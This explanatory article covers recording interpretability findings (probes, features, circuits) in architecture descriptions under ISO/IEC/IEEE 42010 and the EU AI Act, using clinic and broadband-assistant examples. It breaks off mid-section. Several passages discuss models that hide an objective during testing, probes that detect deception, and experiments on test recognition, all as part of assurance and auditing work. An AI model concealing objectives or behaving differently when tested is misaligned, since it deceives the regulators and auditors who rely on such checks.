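# Integrating Interpretability Findings into Architecture Descriptions of AI Systems

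## What architecture descriptions and interpretability findings are

An architecture description is a document, or a set of records, that explains how a system fits together. Engineers write one so that the people who build, run, buy or inspect the system can answer their questions about it without reading all of its code. Mechanistic interpretability is a newer field whose researchers study what a neural network has learned to compute internally and try to connect those computations to the network's behaviour. The two fields developed separately and use several of the same words differently. Both are relevant to any system that contains a neural network whose behaviour matters to someone outside the development team. Engineers can describe everything around the network in the usual way, but they need interpretability findings to describe what happens inside it.

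### The vocabulary of architecture description

The main reference is ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010, a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). It began as IEEE 1471, a recommended practice for software-intensive systems that IEEE (2000) approved in September 2000 and that ISO and IEC later adopted. The three organizations published a joint revision in 2011, which the current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software, systems and enterprise — Architecture description* (2022), replaced.

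In a medical clinic's appointment-booking system, for example, patients pick a time on a web form, a scheduling program checks the time against the doctors' calendars, a database holds the bookings and the patients' phone numbers, and another program sends reminders.

This system has an architecture even if nobody has drawn it. ISO/IEC/IEEE define an architecture as the fundamental concepts or properties of a thing in its environment, and the principles that govern how people build and change it. The clinic's architecture includes the rule that only the scheduling program may write to the database, but not the colour of the web form. The architecture description is the tangible product that expresses the architecture, in this case the clinic's diagrams, tables and notes. One architecture can have several descriptions, each for a different purpose.

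That definition depends heavily on the word "fundamental", and people in the field have argued over it. *Concepts of Architecture, Structure and System* (Wilkinson, Dickerson and Ji, 2018), a position paper for the group that revises the standard, proposes a strict reading in which the architecture consists of the parts and relations that are necessary and sufficient for the whole to emerge. For an old-fashioned torch, these are a stick, a roll of cloth, wax, a flame and the relations among them.

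A stakeholder is any person, role or organisation with an interest, right, share or claim in the system. The clinic's stakeholders include patients, receptionists, developers and the data-protection regulator. Someone who wants to disrupt the system is also a stakeholder, since the architect may need to plan against them. A concern is something relevant or important to a stakeholder, and it is easiest to handle as a question. For example, the regulator asks who can read a patient's phone number, and the receptionist asks what happens to the day's bookings if the database goes down.

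Architects answer such questions in views, and each view follows a viewpoint, which is a set of conventions for making, reading and using a view to address stated concerns. The clinic's architect might adopt a "personal data" viewpoint in which a box means a store of personal data, a circle means a program, and an arrow from box to circle means permission to read. The architect applies these conventions to the clinic to produce a view, in this case a diagram with arrows from the database to the scheduling program and the reminder program. Another clinic could use the same viewpoint and get a different view. In the public draft of the current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2020) compare a viewpoint and a view to a programming language and a program written in it, and to a map's legend and the map.

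A model kind is a type of representation with its own conventions, such as a data-flow diagram or a threat model. The clinic's view might contain a data-flow diagram, which follows a model kind, and a page of explanatory prose, which needs only an informal legend. A correspondence is a recorded relation between elements of a description, such as a table showing which program runs on which server. The 2020 draft gives an example from a car, where one part of the description lists six applications, including the autopilot and the braking software, and another lists four electronic control units. A matrix named "bundledOn" assigns applications to units, and a rule requires every application to be assigned to at least one unit, which a reader can quickly check without knowing anything about cars.

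ISO/IEC/IEEE prescribe no file format or working method. They also do not directly address whether a description includes the right elements, although they note that consistency checks can partly test this. The clinic could therefore meet every formal requirement and still describe its reminder program incorrectly.

### The inside of a trained model

Suppose the clinic now adds an assistant that reads patients' messages and proposes appointments. Its core is a trained model, which is a neural network and the numerical weights it acquired in training. The clinic's diagrams show the assistant as one more circle.

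Most trained models that handle text use a design called the transformer. The software first splits a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network then transforms these lists in a sequence of stages called layers. The numbers it computes at a given layer and text position are called activations, and they vary with the message, while the weights stay fixed after training.

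At each text position, a list of numbers called the residual stream passes from the first layer to the last. Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it. Attention adds information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at a single position and adds the result. If the stream before a layer is r, and attention and the MLP contribute a and m, the stream after the layer is r + a + m. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the stream as a shared communication channel in which later components can use what earlier ones have added. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. One layer may detect the name and another the topic of sport, and the combination yields something like "discussion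 about basketball". After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The additive form lets researchers study what one component contributed without explaining the whole network. They use five main terms for their tools and findings.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. It is often a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. For the clinic, developers could collect the activations at layer 20 for a few thousand messages, label each message as urgent or not, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. Training the probe does not change the model. Sawant and Krejčí liken probes to thermometers, and add that finding information in a layer does not explain how the model uses it.

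A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. The simplest case would be a single neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and pushes the output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it. Real neurons are rarely this specific, and many are active for several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines as the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping combinations. This is why researchers are interested in directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons.

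A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find such directions automatically. It approximates each set of activations as a weighted sum, z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …, where each v is a direction from a large learned dictionary and nearly all the z values are zero. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI developer, used this method to find directions that they labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", "code error" and "sycophantic praise".

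*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the separate step that produces the labels. A language model reads samples of text on which the feature is active and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other samples. The correlation between predicted and actual values is the feature's interpretability score. A label such as "code error" is therefore a scored guess by the language model and isn't part of the network being studied.

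A circuit is a subset of the trained model's components and connections that researchers say carries out some behaviour. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". One part of the circuit matches the second "Aunt" with the first and picks out the word that followed it. Another part copies that word, "Sally", into the stream at the second "Aunt", which makes "Sally" the likely next word. Most current methods find the circuit behind a single output token. Barez and colleagues point out that it is much harder to trace behaviour that unfolds over a long reply.

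An intervention is a deliberate change to activations (removing them, swapping them or adding to them) to test what they cause. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains what interventions add to probes, using a trained model that refuses some requests. Let h be the activations at some layer. A successful probe establishes that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), so knowing h helps predict a refusal. This supports only the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, because another concept in an earlier layer might cause both h and the refusal. An intervention replaces h with a chosen value h′ and compares p(refusal | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary refusal rate. If the rates differ, changing the activations at that layer changes refusal under the test conditions. This does not establish that the researchers have found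 *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. Similar gaps between evidence and claim arise in all tests of probes, features and circuits.

### Words that mean different things in the two fields

To a machine-learning engineer, "architecture" means the layout of the network before training, such as how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how many attention heads it uses. Two trained models can have the same architecture in this sense and have learned quite different things. An auditor who asks for "the architecture of the model" and gets a layer diagram learns the layout but almost nothing about what training produced. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes neurons and attention heads as architectural coordinates, and features as hypotheses about the variables that the trained model uses.

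"Model" is worse, because in the architecture standard it means a representation, like the clinic's data-flow diagram, while in machine learning it means the thing being represented. In logic, a model is a structure that makes a set of sentences true, and Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the standard's definition of architecture comes uncomfortably close to this sense. Writing "trained model" for the network and keeping "model kind" for the standard's term avoids most of the confusion.

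To users of the booking system, a "feature" is something it can do, such as sending reminders by text message. To a statistician who predicts missed appointments, features are input variables, such as the patient's age. Interpretability researchers use the word for something inside the network, but disagree on what. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* reserves it for directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Joshi and colleagues define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace of a representation, and leave its meaning to be determined by experiment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes two other senses that researchers often conflate: the vehicle, which is the pattern in the activations, and the content, which is what that pattern represents. The statement "the urgency feature is at layer 20" makes a claim about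 both. Researchers can be right about the vehicle, a direction that exists and has measurable effects, but wrong that its content is urgency.

The standard defines a specification as information that identifies the requirements, design, behaviour or other expected characteristics of something in a "complete, precise and verifiable manner". The conventions of a viewpoint can meet this definition because people write them. AI developers also specify a great deal, but as Barez and colleagues observe, they specify how a network learns, not what it learns. "Specification" is too strong a term for an interpretability finding, which reports a characteristic that somebody found, whether or not anybody expected it, and is rarely complete.

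### Designed structure and learned structure

The clash of words reflects a difference in where the structure comes from. Somebody at the clinic decided that only the scheduling program may write to the database, and that decision went into both the documents and the code. If the two later differ, the clinic can correct the documents or repair the code so that it does what the architect intended.

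Nobody made decisions like that about the assistant's internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. One of its examples is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. A person would use ordinary sums and carries. A small transformer trained on this task learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. An architect who inferred the network's algorithm from its purpose would have documented the wrong one.

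Common documentation templates assume the designed case. One is arc42, a twelve-section template popular in European industry. According to *RAD-AI* (2026), a proposal for documenting systems with AI components, arc42 assumes that every building block is a deterministic code module with a stable interface. This assumption fails for components that behave probabilistically and change when their data change, even if the code stays the same. *RAD-AI* therefore extends seven of the twelve sections.

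The standard's definitions do not exclude learned mechanisms from architecture. ISO/IEC/IEEE explain in the 2020 draft that the phrase "concepts or properties" in the definition of architecture allows for two philosophies. In the first, an architecture is a conception in somebody's mind, so a mechanism that nobody conceived fits badly, at least until a researcher has formed an idea of it. In the second, an architecture is a property of the thing itself, and a trained model has its mechanisms whether or not anyone has looked for them. The older text leans towards the second philosophy. In it, IEEE held that every system has an architecture, "whether known or not", and that engineers can reconstruct a missing description by reverse engineering. The 2022 edition also allows descriptions of natural systems, which have no designer.

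Reverse engineering a trained model differs from reverse engineering old software. Old software comes in files and functions that people wrote and named, so engineers start with the parts and have to find out what they do. For a neural network, Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps: decompose the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. Researchers already disagree about the first step. A single neuron or attention head can take part in unrelated tasks, and some representations seem to spread over several layers, so the units on the layer diagram are poor candidates for the parts. When a test fails, either the hypothesis or the decomposition may be wrong.

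An interpretability view records findings about the inside of a trained model. These findings are empirical claims, so they can be false in a way that a design decision cannot. A design decision states what the designers intended, so the clinic's rule about who may write to the database remains the rule even when a bug breaks it. But an entry stating that a certain direction at layer 20 stands for urgency is wrong if the model detects urgency by some other route. Readers can judge an entry only if it comes with its evidence and a record of the inputs and model version that the researchers used to get it.

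## Deciding whose questions the view must answer

A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of labelled features from a single layer of a trained model, most of them irrelevant to what a patient, nurse or regulator wants to know. The architecture standard limits such irrelevant detail by starting with stakeholders and their concerns. The architect must therefore decide who will read the entries in an interpretability view, and what decisions the entries will inform, before anyone analyses activations.

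### From an interest to a checkable concern

Stakeholders tend to state their interests too broadly to test. A patient wants the clinic's assistant to be fair, but "Is it fair?" has no single answer. The architect can ask a narrower question: if two sets of messages describe the same symptoms and differ only in how fluently the patients write, does the share that the assistant marks as urgent differ by more than two percentage points? This question specifies the inputs, the comparison and the result that would count as a failure. Once the architect also specifies the model version, two people who run the test should get about the same answer.

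The patient may also worry about age or disability, which the narrower question leaves out, and a good result on fluency is not evidence about either. The architect should therefore record the original interest next to the concern, so that readers can see what was omitted.

The table below does the same for four stakeholders. It covers the case where a software company sells the assistant to the clinic, and the assistant marks each message as urgent or not urgent before proposing an appointment.

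| Stakeholder | Interest | Checkable concern | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at the software company | Why do some urgent messages get late appointments? | Does the layer 20 probe score last month's wrongly marked messages as urgent? | Probe scores on those messages, and an intervention to test whether the trained model uses the information |
| Regulator | Is the company's description of the assistant true? | Does the current version mark messages by symptoms, as the documentation states, when only the patient's name or fluency changes? | Pairs of messages that differ in one respect |
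| Nurse who oversees the assistant | When should I overrule it? | For which kinds of message is "not urgent" wrong more than once in fifty times? | Error rates by kind of message, measured against clinicians' judgements |
| Patient | Why did I wait three weeks? | What part did the assistant's mark play in my booking, and what in my message led to it? | The log of the booking, and repeated runs with parts of the message changed |

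Only the developer's concern clearly requires examining activations. If the probe scores the wrongly marked messages as urgent, the information was available at layer 20, and the fault is probably in how later layers use it. If the probe scores them as not urgent, the trained model may never have extracted the information, or the probe may not work on messages of that kind. These faults need different repairs, but the assistant's outputs look the same in every case.

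The company can answer the nurse's concern without opening the trained model. An internal finding would help the nurse only if it explained a pattern in the errors. For example, the trained model might rely heavily on emotional wording and so give calm descriptions of serious symptoms too low a mark. A nurse who knew this could read calm messages more carefully.

The patient's concern is about one decision. A finding that holds on average over thousands of messages does not explain why one message got its mark, so somebody would have to repeat the tests on that message. An architect who lists "patients" as readers of the interpretability view has to decide whether the clinic can provide explanations of individual decisions.

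Concerns can also conflict. If the clinic published the phrases that make the assistant mark a message as urgent, some patients would use them to jump the queue. The architect could give the regulator the full entry and the public a shorter account, as long as the description records that both exist.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The company must include concerns that come from the law. In the European Union the main source is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest documentation duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit among its examples. The clinic's assistant would probably not count as high-risk if it only booked routine appointments, but it probably would if it triaged emergency patients, as we assume here.

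The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, who uses the system under its own authority. Here the software company is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has the full definitions.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, the documentation must show that the system complies with the Act and give authorities the information they need to assess this "in a clear and comprehensive form". Smaller companies may provide the contents in a simplified way, on a form that the Commission must create.

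The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents. Point 2(b) covers the design specifications: the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices and the reasons for them, the optimisation goal that the developers set, and "the relevance of the different parameters". "Parameters" seems unlikely to mean the trained model's weights, because the items around the phrase concern choices that people made. Under that stricter reading, the company would have to explain billions of learned numbers. The company can probably meet point 2(b) by describing the training objective and the intended logic. Such a description can be sincere and still differ from the algorithm that the network learned, as with the transformer that learned modular addition.

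Point 2(c) requires a description of the system architecture that explains how software components "build on or feed into each other". This is the Act's most direct requirement for an architecture description. A diagram would probably meet it by showing the trained model as one box, preceded by a program that cleans up messages and followed by the scheduling program.

Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the human oversight measures needed under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs. Paragraph 4(c) on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers can "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools and methods. Other parts of paragraph 4 cover the system's limitations, people's tendency to rely too much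 on its output, and the ability to override or stop it.

Paragraph 4(c) is the closest of these provisions to interpretability, but it is weak. It mentions the tools only as an example, and the whole paragraph applies "as appropriate and proportionate". Seth and Sankarapu (2026) of Lexsi Labs point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that 4(c) sets no threshold for how faithful an interpretation must be and no method for checking one. A provider could technically comply with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that seem to have influenced the output most. The nurse would see highlighted words next to each mark, with no assurance that the highlights reflect what the trained model computed.

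Article 14 also directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists as ranging from risk management to cybersecurity. The nurse is there partly to catch errors that the company's own tests missed. An average error rate is of limited use for that, so the nurse's row in the table includes a question about kinds of message.

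Article 86 sets out the affected person's right. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, with an exception for one category. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The patient would therefore ask the clinic, which bought the assistant and may know very little about its internals.

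The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An AlgoSoc commentary published before the Act's adoption notes that the right's added value is questionable if data protection law already contains a right to explanation, but argues that it can still be useful. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC asks for more from the official guidelines, proposing that deployers should have to explain decisions proactively and that people who get no proper explanation should have a clear way to complain.

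None of these provisions requires evidence about the trained model's internal mechanisms. The same seems true of the separate documentation duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models that other companies build into their products. The text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces requires "the architecture and number of parameters" (architecture in the machine-learning engineer's sense), design specifications and the training process. The Act's duties mostly concern design, data, testing and supervision, which is slightly odd because the Commission's overview justifies the Act partly by the difficulty of finding out why an AI system made a decision.

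Interpretability findings are optional for now, but they could enter the documentation in two ways. First, the contents of Annex IV are a minimum, and the documentation has to demonstrate compliance, so a company that bases a compliance claim on how its trained model works should be ready to support that claim. If the company writes that the assistant "detects symptoms and ignores the patient's nationality", an authority may reasonably want to see why it believes so. Second, Article 11 empowers the Commission to amend Annex IV in the light of technical progress, so the Commission could add interpretability findings if they became reliable enough.

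### The new dates and the missing standards

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties but did not change the wording of Article 14, Article 86 or Annex IV. The original general date was 2 August 2026. Articles 11 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I. The regulation cites delays in producing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities as the reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU mainly bought itself time.

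The rules apply to systems that go on sale before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Many trained models could therefore stay in use for years with no legal duty to document them in this way.

The status of Article 86 is less clear. The amendment did not postpone it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which predates the amendment, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. On paper, the right to an explanation already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start to apply in December 2027. Until then, it is doubtful how far a patient or loan applicant could enforce the right.

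Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into something engineers can follow. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act, and a reference in the EU's Official Journal then gives it "presumption of conformity". This means authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

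So far this has happened for quality management. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in support of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Official Journal published its reference on 14 October 2026. The standard covers how a provider should set up and maintain its quality management system, but it doesn't specify what the software company should record about its trained model's activations.

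Other standards are at earlier stages. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national members as a draft in May. A cybersecurity standard reached the same stage that month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as its publication date. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists a trustworthiness framework among the standards under development. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to ensure that the drafting process becomes more open. Openness matters to patients and other affected people because the standards will influence which of their concerns a provider must answer and with what evidence.

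Point 7 of Annex IV requires providers who apply no harmonised standards to describe in detail how they meet the requirements. A company that wants to use internal findings could include its interpretability view in that description.

### What existing documents record

Most existing templates have no place for such a view. *RAD-AI*, from March 2026, is one of the most direct attempts to fit architecture documentation to Annex IV. It changes existing arc42 sections and adds a new one on operation, which covers monitoring, retraining, deployment and rollback after a failure. It also adds three kinds of annotation to C4, a notation for drawing software at four levels of detail. One of them divides a diagram into a deterministic region and a region where outputs are probabilistic.

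Its developers, Larsen and Moghaddam, tested the extensions by dividing Annex IV into ten categories, such as data governance and human oversight, and asking six software architects to score the templates on each. A template got 2 points for a category if it had a dedicated place for the required information, 1 if it had a place without AI-specific detail, and 0 if it had none. The extensions raised arc42's average score from 7.3 to 18.5 out of 20 and C4's from 5.2 to 14.6. The architects agreed well with one another (Fleiss' kappa was about 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

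The rise from 36% to 93% shows that the extended template has a place for more of the information Annex IV requires. *RAD-AI* cautions that the score does not measure whether a completed document would satisfy the law, and a company could fill every section with false statements without changing it. The developers also used the same gap analysis to design the extensions and to evaluate them, which favours their own template, as they acknowledge. There were only six raters, and they did not write documentation for a real system. The result is good evidence that standard templates leave out much of what Annex IV requires, but weaker evidence that the extended template would produce better documents.

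*RAD-AI* treats a trained model as a building block with its own row in a registry. The row holds an identifier and version, the machine-learning framework, a fingerprint of the training data, the training settings, the main performance measure and its acceptance threshold, the deployment status, the owner, and the date of the last retraining. The row is useful for an interpretability view because each entry in the view has to point to an exact model version. But it doesn't describe anything the model learned.

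Explainability is one column of a matrix whose rows are AI components. The other columns are fairness, human oversight, privacy and safety. Each cell gives a method or measure, a threshold, how often somebody checks it, and who is responsible. The example for explainability is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input variables. For a system that predicts missed appointments, SHAP might attribute most of one prediction to the patient's past absences, but it would not show how the model combined its inputs. Explainability is also a reason for a design decision in the worked example, where a transport service chooses decision trees over a neural network because it will have to explain its routes to the public.

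The developers also applied the extensions to two published AI platforms, at Uber and Netflix. For each platform, standard documentation partly captured two of ten AI-specific concerns and fully captured none, while the extended version fully captured eight and partly captured the other two. The ten concerns cover matters such as versions, data, drift, testing and fairness, but none covers the mechanism a trained model has learned. This is more a limit of scope than a fault, since *RAD-AI* targets conventional machine-learning systems and leaves large language models to future work. An architect could still link an interpretability view to the registry row, as *RAD-AI* already does with model cards, which are short reports on a model's intended use and performance.

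Earlier work had a similar gap. In 2022 Heyn, Knauss and Pelliccione proposed a compositional framework for distributed AI systems. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them, to derive rules for keeping many views consistent. The framework helps architects organise their viewpoints, but they must still decide what each viewpoint contains.

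AI companies publish documents called system cards when they release major models. Seth and Sankarapu place these among the methods designed to describe observable output and compliance with procedures. That is most of what the cards contain, but some also report internal findings. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, described experiments in which researchers suppressed internal representations related to recognising a test and measured how the model's behaviour changed. Such a finding could become an entry, since it includes an intervention and a named model version. However, the company chose the questions, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment without access to the weights.

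### Which concerns need internal evidence

Interpretability work is expensive, so an architect should know which concerns ordinary tests can settle. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests are sufficient for checking limits on bias and robustness, and for showing that a model has some capability. Showing that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, they argue, requires internal evidence. They consider this problem pressing because, across an inventory of 21 laws, frameworks and other governance instruments, they find that governments increasingly presume evidence of such properties.

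One successful demonstration proves that a model can write a working computer virus, but no number of clean tests proves that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

Probability makes this more precise. Let H be the hypothesis that the trained model has a hidden objective. After a clean test result, the odds of H are

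odds after = odds before × P(clean | H) / P(clean | not H).

Suppose the regulator starts with a 5% probability of H. If concealment is perfect, a clean result is equally likely whether or not H is true, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5% however many tests the company runs. If the tests would expose a hidden objective one time in five, the ratio is 0.8 and a clean result lowers the probability to about 4%. Behavioural tests therefore provide some evidence here unless concealment is perfect, and varied tests can add to it.

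Internal evidence could be much more informative. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Suppose a probe for hidden objectives worked about as well on whole models, flagging 95% of those that had one and 1% of the rest. If it didn't flag a model, the probability that the model had a hidden objective would fall from 5% to about 0.3%.

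A clean probe result does not prove that a hidden objective is absent either. Researchers trained and tested those probes on examples of deception they already had, but a hidden objective could involve a different kind of computation or become active only on an input nobody tried. If the probe's real detection rate for such an objective were 10%, a clean result would lower the probability only from 5% to about 4.6%, a smaller reduction than the imperfect behavioural tests provide. The regulator would usually not know the real detection rate.

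Other evidence in the paper has similar limits. In one experiment on models that reason at length before answering, a probe for refusal showed a sharp drop during the reasoning. This change was invisible in the output, and it would interest a developer who wanted to know why a model answered a request it should have refused. But the researchers already knew to look for refusal. In another experiment, teams competed to uncover a hidden objective. Those with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had neither the tools nor access to the data, so the comparison does not show how much the tools contributed.

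Seth and Sankarapu accept much of this objection. They write that mechanistic interpretability is "not yet mature enough" to close the gap on its own, and they recommend voluntary trials before any legal mandate. The objection does not defeat their argument that behavioural tests cannot establish the absence of a well-concealed objective. However, their table marks internal evidence as "needed" for absence claims, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that it is enough. Internal tests can make concealment harder, because a model would have to hide the objective in its activations as well as in its answers. But how strongly a negative result supports a claim of absence still depends on how likely the test was to find the objective if it existed.

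The architect can word a concern so that the available evidence can answer it. A regulator might naturally ask, "Does the trained model have a hidden objective?", but no entry can give adequate evidence for the answer "no". A better question is which kinds of hidden objective the company searched for, which behavioural and internal tests it used, and how often the same tests found objectives that researchers had planted in similar models. The company might answer that it found none, using tests that had detected eight of ten planted objectives. With access to the tests and the models, the regulator can check every part of that answer and then judge whether the planted objectives resemble the ones that matter.

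## Writing the viewpoint and the form of an entry

Once the architect has a list of checkable concerns, they can decide what form the answers will take. In the architecture standard, the viewpoint specifies this form. ISO/IEC/IEEE note in the public draft of the current edition that a viewpoint can serve as a contract, because the architect and stakeholders agree on the notation before the detailed work starts, which reduces surprises later. Early agreement is especially useful for interpretability findings, because an analyst who has already seen the data can often find wording that fits the data, whether or not it answers the regulator's question.

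### What the standard requires of a viewpoint

The free sample of the 2022 edition contains the definitions, the conformance clause and the beginning of the conceptual part. It gives only the headings of three parts that matter here: clause 6.9 on correspondences, clause 8 on viewpoints and model kinds, and Annex B, which includes a template for viewpoints. Their text is freely available only in the draft that went to a vote in December 2020, so the requirements below come from that draft. Some wording changed between the two versions, so an architect who wants to claim conformance needs the final text. For example, the draft handles relations between whole descriptions separately from relations between their elements, whereas in the 2022 edition a whole description can count as an element of another.

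Under clause 8.1 of the draft, a viewpoint must state which concerns it covers and which stakeholders typically hold them. It must also name any associated stakeholder perspectives, which are ways of thinking about a system (such as an operator's), and the aspects of the system that refine the concerns, such as its structure or behaviour. It must also specify the model kinds and legends to use, the relations among the parts of a view, and the viewpoint's sources.

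Clause 8.1 also recommends correspondence methods and view methods. A correspondence method is a rule that correspondences must satisfy, such as that every application in the car must run on at least one control unit. A view method is an instruction for making, reading or analysing a view. Clause 8.3 requires view methods when people need guidance on constructing or using the view, and anyone who works with activations needs such guidance. The method should explain how data from an outside source become elements of the view. For an interpretability view, this covers every step from the raw activations to the written claim, including the choice of inputs, layer, training method and threshold.

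Clause 8.2 requires a model kind to have its own concerns, notation, contents, view methods, version and sources. Annex B offers several ways to define one, including a template for users to fill in and a metamodel, which sets out the entities that can appear, their attributes, their relationships and the constraints that apply. Annex B also suggests listing the issues for which a viewpoint is unsuitable, as an "antidote" to overuse.

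### Whether a learned mechanism counts as architecture

A viewpoint governs views of an architecture, so the architect has to decide whether a mechanism that nobody designed belongs in an architecture. The 2022 edition gives some support for including it. ISO/IEC/IEEE accept natural systems as subjects and write that an architecture can pertain to a thing's elements, their interactions, its behaviour and its structure, none of which needs a designer. If a biologist may write an architecture description of a cell, an engineer may presumably write one that covers the learned part of a neural network.

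The argument against counting a single circuit as architecture rests on the word "fundamental" in the definition of architecture. A trained model contains many mechanisms, and most of them matter little to the system as a whole. The clinic's assistant would still book appointments if it lost the circuit that completes "Aunt Sally". Wilkinson and colleagues propose a strict reading that excludes this circuit because the system as a whole does not need it. The definition also includes principles that govern how the system evolves, but nobody governs the evolution of a single circuit, which the next round of training may remove.

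In an annex to the draft, ISO/IEC/IEEE explain that the definition reflects a need to understand and control the elements that contribute to a thing's "utility, cost, time and risk within its environment". On this reading, whether a mechanism is fundamental depends on how people use the system. The architect can then decide whether a learned mechanism belongs in the view by asking whether a change to it would change the answer to a recorded concern, or whether another part of the system depends on it. The clinic's urgency direction belongs in the view if the scheduling program acts on a probe that reads it. The copying circuit does not, though it might if the clinic is worried about the assistant putting one patient's name in another patient's letter.

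A learned mechanism can therefore be architecture, but only if it passes the test. The architect needs evidence that the mechanism matters in real use, because a circuit that explains sixty tidy prompts may have little effect on live traffic. Findings that fail the test can go in an appendix, since the draft allows a description to include information that belongs to no view.

A probe that runs in the live system is easier to classify. Engineers chose to put it there, so it is a designed component under any interpretation of the standard, even though the activations it reads are not.

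### The viewpoint and its three model kinds

The rest of this section uses an invented broadband company whose customer-service assistant can look up accounts. The company built the assistant on an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download, and trained the model further on its own chats. The company's architect could use the template in Annex B to write the viewpoint as follows.

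| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Learned mechanisms, version 1.0 |
| Concerns | What can a monitor read from the trained model's activations? Which internal components does a stated behaviour depend on? |
| Unsuitable for | Average error rates, explanations of single replies, proof that a hidden objective is absent |
| Typical stakeholders | Developers, the data-protection officer, regulators, auditors |
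| Perspectives and aspects | Operation and assurance; information and behaviour |
| Model kinds | Probe readout, feature inventory, causal subgraph |
| Relations among parts of the view | A probe can read the direction of a listed feature; a subgraph can use listed features as nodes |
| Correspondence methods | Three rules that software checks |
| View methods | Written procedures for choosing inputs, running each analysis and wording its claim |
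| Sources | The papers and code behind each procedure |

The three model kinds are separate because they support different claims.

A probe readout describes one probe, the layer and text position where it reads, and the property it detects. For a logistic regression, the probability is p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A monitor raises a flag when p exceeds a threshold t. The claim in this model kind must be limited to decodability, meaning that the probe can read the property from these activations on inputs of this sort.

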